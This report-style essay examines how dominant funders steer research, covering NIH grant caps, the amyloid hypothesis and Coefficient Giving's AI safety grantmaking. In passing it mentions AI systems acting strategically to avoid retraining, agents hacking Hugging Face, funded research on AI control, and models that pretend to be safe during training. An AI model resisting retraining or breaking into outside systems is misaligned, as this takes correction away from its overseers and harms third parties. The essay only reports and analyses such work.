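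This number doesn't show that the NIH rejected these people. Some may have had a grant when they did the work, found other money since, or never applied. A paper can also reach 1,000 citations because it describes a popular method, not because its author has bold ideas. *Encouraging Edge Science through NIH Funding Practices*, a policy brief by Bhattacharya and Packalen for Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), cites the study as evidence that review panels are becoming more conservative, but a count of who held grants at a single point in time can't show a trend.

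The average age of NIH grantees rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008, according to *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*. The SIEPR brief argues that this matters because younger scientists are more likely to try new ideas. Reviewers are only part of the cause. The large postwar generation was also ageing, and in 1994 American universities lost the power to force professors to retire.

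Some established investigators also hold several grants at once. In fiscal year 2025, 10.7% of principal investigators had three or more research project grants, 3.6% four or more, and 1.2% five or more, according to NIH's *Request for Information* (2026). The NIH proposed a cap of two, three or four grants per person in that document, and estimated how much money each cap would free.

| Cap on grants per investigator | Money freed | Share of project grant money | Grants this could fund for others |
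|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

A cap of four grants would affect only the 1.2% of investigators who hold five or more, but it would free more than a third as much money as a cap of two. These investigators probably lead or share in some very large projects.

The NIH argues that supporting more investigators means testing more ideas. It cites studies in which each extra dollar for the same scientist produces less, and others in which large teams do less innovative work than small ones. American Action Forum reports that estimates of where returns begin to fall range from $400,000 to $1 million per investigator. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because these studies mostly measure output by papers and citations, and a clinical trial costs far more per paper than a computer analysis.

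Under the main version of the proposal, investigators above the cap could keep their extra grants at first, but would have to give one up each time they renewed another. They could not take on a new grant until they were within the cap. A university could also ask to put a different scientist in charge of a grant. In one of the NIH's examples, an assistant professor in another department takes over an R01. This leaves an obvious loophole, because the assistant professor might run the project in name only.

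NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* reported in August 2026 that about 40% of nearly 3,300 responses opposed the cap on the number of grants, 32% were mixed and 27% supported it. Critics doubted that the number of grants measures how much money a laboratory has, and worried that senior scientists would stop sharing projects with younger ones. About 750 responses suggested capping dollars instead, and about 700 wanted shared grants to count as only part of a grant.

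Only half of the 40% who were opposed wanted no cap. A third named a cap of four as their preferred limit, though some may have picked it only as the least bad option. Across all the responses, about two-thirds chose some cap and about a fifth chose no cap. The NIH warns that the responses are not a scientific survey.

Scientific societies also disagreed. FASEB (2026) recommended a cap of three with several safeguards, while AAI's *Submission by the American Association of Immunologists* (2026) expressed "significant concerns" about a rigid cap, as did AAMC. In August the NIH was still deciding. In 2017 it had proposed a similar limit, using a points system that would have affected about 6% of its investigators, but dropped it in favour of more support for early-career scientists.

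A cap on grants per scientist matters more when one funder dominates a field. With four funders of equal size, each allowing two grants per person, a scientist could hold eight. Few academic biologists could replace a third or fourth NIH grant with money from other funders, so an NIH cap of two or three would almost be a limit on the size of their laboratories.

### The amyloid hypothesis

The best-known accusation that the NIH backed one idea too heavily concerns Alzheimer's disease. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which holds that a buildup of the protein fragment amyloid-beta in the brain sets off the rest of the disease, including tangles of another protein, tau, and the death of brain cells. The hypothesis dominated the field for decades, while a series of drugs targeting amyloid failed in trials. Buck notes that a 2012 national plan promised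 to prevent and effectively treat the disease by 2025.

In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical news outlet STAT that researchers who believed amyloid causes Alzheimer's had shut out their rivals. More than two dozen scientists told her that these researchers had influenced who won grants, published in leading journals and got tenure. Robert Moir, a Harvard neuroscientist, had struggled to win support for his idea that amyloid helps defend the brain against microbes. Ruth Itzhaki, who worked in Britain and could apply to other funders, met similar resistance to her research linking Alzheimer's to the herpes virus. Her experience suggests that any problem lay as much with opinion in the field as with the NIH.

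This testimony deserves some weight because so many people described the same thing. But the NIH rejects most applications on every subject, and a rejected scientist can rarely tell whether the reviewers were hostile to the theory or just unimpressed by the plan. A fair test would compare the scores of amyloid applications with those of equally strong applications based on rival theories, but nobody seems to have published one.

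Critics also point to an influential 2006 paper about one form of amyloid. Its authors retracted it in 2024 because some of its images had been manipulated. The retraction is embarrassing for the field but does little to weaken the amyloid hypothesis, which was already dominant in 2006 and rests mainly on other evidence.

Much of that evidence is genetic. Rare mutations that change how the body makes amyloid-beta cause Alzheimer's in middle age. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid-beta comes from, and most develop the brain changes of Alzheimer's by about 40. Another rare variant of the same gene reduces amyloid production and seems to protect the Icelanders who carry it. Given evidence like this, even an unbiased panel would have given amyloid projects good scores.

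Drugs that remove amyloid have also started to work, but only modestly. In a trial with about 1,800 participants, published in 2023, lecanemab slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. The difference was only 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and some doctors doubt that patients or their families would notice it. The drug can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. These results suggest that amyloid contributes to the disease, but removing it after symptoms appear helps only a little.

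The critics could still be right about the balance of funding. The NIH can afford to back several hypotheses, and researchers would probably learn less from a hundredth amyloid project than from the first serious test of a rival hypothesis. Their criticism is strongest for the years when Alzheimer's research had little money. Annual NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from around half a billion dollars in the early 2010s to more than $3 billion a decade later, mostly because Congress insisted on it.

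Researchers are now testing a much wider range of ideas. In a 2025 review, Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 138 drugs in clinical trials for Alzheimer's, most of which targeted something other than amyloid, such as inflammation, tau or the signals between brain cells. Companies pay for many of these trials, so the count doesn't measure the NIH's own choices. But the NIH paid for a trial of valacyclovir, a herpes drug, in 120 people with early Alzheimer's. The researchers reported in 2025 that the drug had not slowed the disease. One small trial can't settle whether infections play a part, and it came more than 20 years after Itzhaki's early papers on the herpes virus.

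### How much does it cost to redirect a scientist?

A dominant funder can change what a field studies only if scientists are willing to do the research it wants to fund. The economist Kyle Myers measured this willingness in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using the NIH's requests for applications, which set aside money for topics the agency has chosen. He compared the text of each request with scientists' earlier work to estimate how much each scientist would have to change topic to apply, and how much more money it took to attract those whose earlier work was less similar.

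Myers found that it takes a lot of extra money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. This makes sense, because a scientist who moves to a new topic has to learn its methods, may have to hire different people and buy different equipment, and loses the advantage of preliminary results. But Myers also estimated that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost to the NIH.

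A simple example shows why the price can be so high. Suppose that switching topics would cost a laboratory the equivalent of $100,000, whether or not its application succeeds. If the chance of winning is p, the grant must be larger by

extra award = $100,000 / p

for the application to be worth the trouble. With a 50% chance of success, an extra $200,000 is enough. At the NIH's 2025 success rate of 13%, the extra award must be about $770,000. The funder could instead offer better odds. If the grant is worth $2.4 million, raising the chance of success from 13% to a little over 17% has the same effect on the applicant's average return.

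According to Buck, scientists whose salaries depend on grants have an incentive to study whatever topic will get funding, which suggests they would be more flexible than this. That is compatible with Myers's findings, because Myers measured how much it costs to draw scientists away from fields in which they could usually still apply for an ordinary grant. A scientist whose field has lost its main funder lacks that option, and may change topics for no extra money or leave research.

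### What changed between 2024 and 2025

A dominant funder can redirect its money quickly, as the NIH did in 2025. According to WXXI News, funding for research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities fell by more than $1 billion, or 29%, between 2024 and 2025. Machine learning and artificial intelligence gained $468 million, and networking and information technology gained $368 million. The changes matched the administration's priorities, which included ending diversity programs and supporting AI research. A government spokeswoman didn't comment directly on the figures but defended the NIH's funding strategy as rigorous and unbiased.

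The $1 billion that minority health researchers lost was only about 2% of the NIH's budget, but it was more than a quarter of their NIH funding in a single year. No other funder could have made a cut this large to the field so quickly, and few could have replaced the money.

The figures probably overstate how much the science changed. The NIH's spending categories overlap, so a heart disease project that uses machine learning can count towards both heart disease and AI. Scientists had good reason to emphasise AI in their proposals and to avoid words the administration disliked. Mariana Stern, a professor at the University of Southern California, told WXXI News that she had to reframe her grants and remove the word "equity" from the name of her research center. Some projects that seem to have disappeared from minority health may be continuing under other descriptions.

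Other losses were real, including those at a San Francisco Bay Area cancer registry that Scarlett Lin Gomez runs with money from the National Cancer Institute. The registry's funding fell from $5.4 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025 and $3.7 million in 2026. Gomez had about 50 employees, let about seven go in the first year, and expected to lose five or six more in the second. If Myers is right about how hard it is for scientists to change direction, few of those who lose minority health funding will move into AI, and most of the new money will go to scientists whose work was already close to AI.

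## What is known about how Coefficient Giving steers AI safety research?

Coefficient Giving steers AI safety research by choosing which risks to work on, publishing lists of topics it wants to fund, and recruiting people to start organisations it thinks are missing. Its staff describe these methods openly, but outsiders can't tell how much the methods change what researchers study, because the organisation publishes only some of its grants and none of the applications it rejects.

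### From applications to headhunting

Coefficient Giving steers research partly by choosing which risks to prioritise before anyone applies. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, the organisation's chief executive and president, describe a focus on the worst risks, such as AI-designed bioweapons or humans losing control of advanced systems. They are often sceptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms. A researcher who studies biased hiring software would probably not fit this focus, however good the proposal.

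Projects that do fit can get money in several ways, according to Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Some people apply, often in response to a public call, and the investigator may reshape their proposal. Existing grantees can get renewals, and staff try especially hard to expand the best performers. Staff also design new organisations, look for founders, and help them get started. Muehlhauser's team has moved towards this last method and closed a public call to free up staff for it.

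*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, an earlier post from the same team, calls this "active grantmaking" and says the funder never receives good applications for most of the work it would like to see. The missing projects include tools to verify international AI treaties, better security for AI companies' models, and policy advice in neglected countries. In 2026 Coefficient Giving added *Project Tailwind*, a public search for founders with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals.

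The NIH also sets aside money for chosen topics, but it then mostly waits to see who applies. Coefficient Giving may come up with the idea for a project itself, and may also choose who runs it. Founders still have some influence, because staff reshape each project around the founder's strengths and views.

Staff also affect how fast an existing line of research grows. Coefficient Giving says its staff have encouraged grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with its new grant. Muehlhauser expected a newly hired grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. One new employee, following their own interests, can therefore direct about as much money as an independent funder does in a whole annual round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round came to $34.33 million, according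 to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

### The 2025 call for technical research

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), published under its old name, Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed public statement of what the organisation wants from researchers. The organisation expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to answer within two weeks.

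The call listed 21 research areas. Staff marked eight as favourites and warned that proposals in three others would face a high bar.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking AI systems to find and fix their weaknesses | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as pretending to be safe during training | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making a model's internal workings easier to understand | 7 | 1 | 1 |
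| Predicting behaviour from theory | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **21** | **8** | **3** |

Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a secondary account, gives the number of areas as eight in one version and 21 in another. The lower number may come from counting only the favourites.

Researchers could propose topics outside the list, but staff gave priority to the listed areas. Every project also had to study large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or produce insights that could plausibly apply to them. Staff acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of the most important research. Favoring familiar areas is a sensible way to avoid judging proposals badly, but an area can miss out because nobody on the staff knows it well. In the medical school experiment by Boudreau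 and colleagues, experts seemed to mark down unfamiliar ideas for a similar reason.

The areas with a high bar were new kinds of AI model that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks, and "moonshots" for controlling AI far more capable than people. This fits oddly with the rest of the call, which argued that many current techniques will probably fail on such systems and that fundamental research seems necessary. The bar may be high for moonshots because most are bad and the good ones are hard to identify. Still, applicants with an entirely new approach faced a higher bar than those with another way to attack a chatbot.

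The call's description doesn't include the number of applications or awards, so the $40 million is what Open Philanthropy planned to spend and may not be what it spent. If it spent exactly that, the call accounted for about a quarter of its $157 million in technical research grants for 2025. Computer scientists at Waterloo and Carleton received one grant of the kind the call described, worth $412,500 over two years, to make AI agents safer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). It isn't clear whether the money came from this call.

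A separate call for proposals covered AI governance. *Announcing Open Philanthropy’s AI governance and policy RFP* lists six subjects, including law, company policy and international governance. Open Philanthropy also offered to pass strong proposals to more than 20 other philanthropists.

### What kinds of work get the money?

Coefficient Giving's public list groups grants by fund, and the AI fund mixes research with policy and training. Based on the organisation's own totals, technical research received roughly 32% to 45% of the AI money in 2025, depending on whether the published total includes governance. The rest went to policy, security and training people for the field.

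Staff have described a few very large grants for 2026, including those to Resolution for alignment research and to Epoch AI. Redwood Research's grant is partly for its work on AI control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to get around its restrictions. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. These four grants total about $308 million, close to a third of the $1 billion the organisation expects to commit this year. About three-quarters of the $308 million goes to Resolution and Redwood. Staff chose which grants to publicise, so these four aren't a fair sample of the year's grants.

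The pattern in 2024 was different, by one outsider's count. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in technical grants for the year so far, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Technical funding excluding evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The author sorted most grants by name alone and warned of possible errors. The large research grants of 2026 suggest that the organisation has since put much more money into making AI systems safe, as well as measuring them.

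The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, lists 11 projects funded by a company-backed program in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Their titles suggest that seven test or measure what AI systems can do or how well safeguards hold, two build monitors or detectors, and two study groups of AI agents. None is obviously about a model's internal workings, the subject of seven of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's call. So the company-backed program favored evaluations, much as Open Philanthropy did in 2024, although Open Philanthropy did not choose these projects.

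Research outside the call's 21 areas can sometimes get funding elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) funds work on how AI systems can cooperate, which was not one of those areas. For example, it gave Eugene Vinitsky $150,974 to study how AI systems adapt quickly and safely to new teams. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a separate selection process, but many of its grantees have also received money from Coefficient Giving, according to Muehlhauser, so it is less of an alternative than that process suggests.

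### What the unpublished grants could hide

Missing grants can greatly change the apparent priorities. If, for example, 30% of the $287 million that Manifund found in the public database for 2026 were for alignment research, adding Resolution's missing $160 million would raise the share to 55%. That one missing entry could have misled someone who used the database to decide which subjects were neglected.

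The database also doesn't capture the organisation's advice to other donors. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that these donors decline most of its recommendations, though its advice still often gets a group funded. A critic replied that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed this, especially for his governance team. The figure is now out of date, since other donors provided roughly a fifth of the money that Coefficient Giving directed across all its causes in 2025.

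The reasons for rejections are even harder to see. In the same 2024 exchange, Muehlhauser complained that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy rejected someone were wrong. He said it often turned down work that staff thought was good, because another funder suited it better or staff had other priorities that quarter. He may well be right, but applicants who aren't given a reason have to guess, and may drop a subject that the funder would have supported a year later.

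### Testimony from grantees and critics

The most direct testimony about Coefficient Giving's influence comes from Lewars, who describes strategy meetings that considered the funder's likely reaction. His account is believable, since anyone who depends on one donor would do the same, but it doesn't show that the organisations changed their plans as a result. Lewars also doesn't name the organisations. He runs a global health fund, so some of the meetings may have had nothing to do with AI.

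Other critics name subjects they think the funder neglects. One commenter on Muehlhauser's recruiting post wanted more money for human intelligence amplification, which aims to make people smarter so that they can deal with AI better. The commenter had asked a few people whether it was worth applying to be a grantmaker in that area, and got no reply. According to an appeal to donors posted on the Effective Altruism Forum before Coefficient Giving changed its name, the funder considered most work on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals) below its standard.

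The same appeal estimated that organisations in the categories Open Philanthropy avoided could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round. These are one person's guesses, but they show how a large funder's choices can affect applicants to a smaller one. If many rejected groups turn to the same small fund, it has to reject most of them too.

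A list of neglected subjects is hard to interpret, because every unfunded subject has people who believe in it and some of them are wrong. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including METR, which tests AI systems, and MATS, which trains researchers. Almost all of them had already received money from Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser replied that such groups can remain short of money because they want other donors, further spending would fall below the funder's bar, or the funder's staff have no time to look at them again. The commenter's complaint is about how much the groups receive, so it is little evidence of which ideas the funder likes.

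Some people object to what the funder supports. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that at least two grants from an earlier call for tests of AI agents went to professors who were also developing agents. One of these grants, worth $1,045,620, paid for a software engineering benchmark at Princeton. The public can learn about a dangerous ability from a benchmark, but developers can also use it as a goal to work towards.

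Researchers may also avoid criticising their funders. In the 2024 exchange with Muehlhauser, the critic guessed that publicly attacking Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt a group's chances of getting a grant, and that criticising Open Philanthropy would matter much less. The critic gave no example of this happening. Muehlhauser considered disagreement from grantees normal and said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected major premises of its work. Both could be right, because the donors who provide the money may be less tolerant of criticism than the staff.

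### Why other donors might do 2 to 5 times better

Coefficient Giving has itself described gaps in its work. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its staff wrote that they could typically offer other donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the grants Good Ventures would drop first if it had less to spend. Its average grant could still be very good.

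A funder that was free to support anything would move money from its weakest grants to better opportunities until they were equally good, so if a difference lasts, something must be limiting where the money can go. Coefficient Giving's staff mention several obstacles. Good Ventures turns down some work that staff consider outstanding, such as that of certain conservative policy groups. Groups that work on European policy benefit from having European donors. Many of the best grantees also want each funder to provide only a minority of their money. A project can therefore struggle for funding even when Coefficient Giving's staff admire it.

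Part of the advantage comes from being a different donor, and not from finding better projects. Suppose a group will take only half of its money from Good Ventures, so every dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Let a dollar given to this group do v times as much good as a marginal Good Ventures dollar. The outside donor's dollar does v directly. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth v, so the total benefit is

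v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

In this example, the outside donor does 2 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grants if v is 1.5, and 5 times as much if v is 3. Groups only 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as the marginal grants are therefore enough to produce the whole range of 2 to 5 times.

The 2 to 5 figure may be unreliable, because staff gave it without a calculation in an article meant to attract donors. It also dates from October 2025, before the organisation's AI grants roughly tripled. The multiple may now be smaller if new donors have closed some of the gaps, or larger if Good Ventures had to fund weaker projects to spend so much more.

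Staff also admitted that they had been slow to act on their view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and in 2025 they were trying to catch up. This fits the fall in technical grants that the outside analysis found. Staff were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting some of this research independently. But that fund was far too small to make up for a long period of neglect by the main funder.

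Small, early projects may be another gap. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that this part of the field needs many more funders and evaluators. EA Funds had an interest in saying so, since it was launching a fund for such projects. However, a large funder that is short of staff would be expected to leave this gap, because a $50,000 grant can take nearly as long to investigate as a much bigger one.

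### Do researchers simply agree with the funder?

Researchers and Coefficient Giving may have chosen the same topics because they looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, so the overlap doesn't show that researchers chose those topics for the money. For example, when AI systems began to act strategically to avoid retraining, scientists could find that interesting without seeing a grant advertisement.

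Researchers also influence the funder. Technical advisers helped Open Philanthropy draw up its 2025 list, and one of its favourite topics was testing methods of AI control, which Redwood Research had pioneered. Semafor reports that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still funds it. So a grantee developed an idea, and the funder then asked other researchers to work on it. The UK's AI Security Institute has also taken up control research, and OpenAI brought in Redwood after OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither the institute nor OpenAI depends on Coefficient Giving for its budget, which suggests that the idea is useful and not just fashionable among Coefficient Giving's grantees.

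But agreement between organisations is weaker evidence when their staff come from the same community. One person who looked into the backgrounds of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving and four other AI safety funders found few with grantmaking experience outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These funders may like the same project because they learned to think about AI in the same way.

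AI companies also influence the research agenda. They build the models that most safety researchers study and decide how much of those models outsiders can see. They also help pay for the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the Frontier Model Forum's program. Many researchers hope to work at these companies, which gives them a reason to choose topics the companies find useful. If Coefficient Giving closed, the field might follow the companies more closely.

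A dominant funder with few procedures can also back unusual work quickly. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's $10 million grant 12 days after its first conversation with him, before an NIH panel would have met. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so his ability was less in doubt than whether top mathematicians can help with AI safety.

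Coefficient Giving has funded work that contradicts its own views or the findings of other work it funded. Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers, from groups it had funded, on whether language models could help people make biological weapons. One found that the models could help people with little laboratory training, while the other found no substantial increase in risk. Coefficient Giving also held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged the funder's thinking.

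These examples suggest that grantees don't have to reach the funder's conclusions. They are weaker evidence that it would support an unpopular research agenda, because both papers and the prize-winning essay addressed questions the funder already considered important. A fairer test would be whether it funds people who think it is asking the wrong questions. The hundreds of dissenting grantees Muehlhauser mentions may include some of these people, but without a list nobody can check how many.

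### Why nobody has done an NIH-style study

Azoulay and Greenblatt could compare 103,164 NIH grant cycles over 35 years, but Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety only since 2015 and made 226 grants in 2025. Each tenth of the 2025 grants would contain about 23, so chance alone would often produce a 15-point difference in renewal rates between the riskiest tenth and the safest. If the true difference were 9.5 percentage points, the second-largest such gap at the NIH, after the one for disruption, a study would need about 430 grants in each tenth to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would require 4,300 grants in all, which would take 19 years to make at the 2025 rate.

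More grants would not solve the other problems. Many grants support a whole organisation, so researchers can't tie a paper to a particular grant as easily as they can with an R01. Without public scores, they can't identify the applicants who narrowly missed out. When staff recruit a founder, there may be no competing application, and nobody can observe the projects staff decided not to create.

Some funders publish counts of applicants. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7%. The Frontier Model Forum's program chose its projects from more than 100 proposals. Coefficient Giving has reported results for at least one call on a different subject, helping people into high-impact careers. Good applications led staff to spend far more than planned, about $13 million for 28 organisations,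 according to *Coefficient Giving*, its page of updates on the Effective Altruism Forum. Totals like these would show how hard it is to win a grant, but researchers would need the applications themselves to learn which ideas are rejected.

Coefficient Giving could use its next public call to test whether its stated preferences change what researchers propose. It would show half of the applicants, chosen at random, a list of research areas with its favourites marked, and the other half the same list without the marks. If 55% of the first half proposed a favourite topic and only 40% of the second half did, the marks would have changed the proposals of about 15% of applicants. With 800 applicants, a difference that large would be easy to detect. The true effect could be larger, because some applicants who saw the unmarked list would hear about the favourites from colleagues.

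Economists could use the same applications to study which ideas the funder prefers. Outside experts who didn't know which applications were funded would rate each one for risk, novelty and quality. Economists would then check whether riskier or more novel applications were funded more or less often than others of similar quality. Reviewers at another funder could also judge the applications without seeing Coefficient Giving's decisions. If they chose mostly the same projects, a second funder of that kind would help rejected researchers less than its budget suggests.

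Coefficient Giving could test whether rejection changes what people study by holding a lottery among proposals that its staff find hard to decide between. If it had 60 such proposals and money for 30, for example, it would pick 30 at random, then follow all 60 applicants for three years to see who found other money, changed subject or left the field. Sixty people are too few to detect a small effect, so several calls or several funders would have to pool their results. Applicants would need to agree to confidential sharing of their proposals, and some would refuse. The main expense would be the follow-up. Picking at random should not make the grants much worse, because the staff had no clear preference among these proposals.
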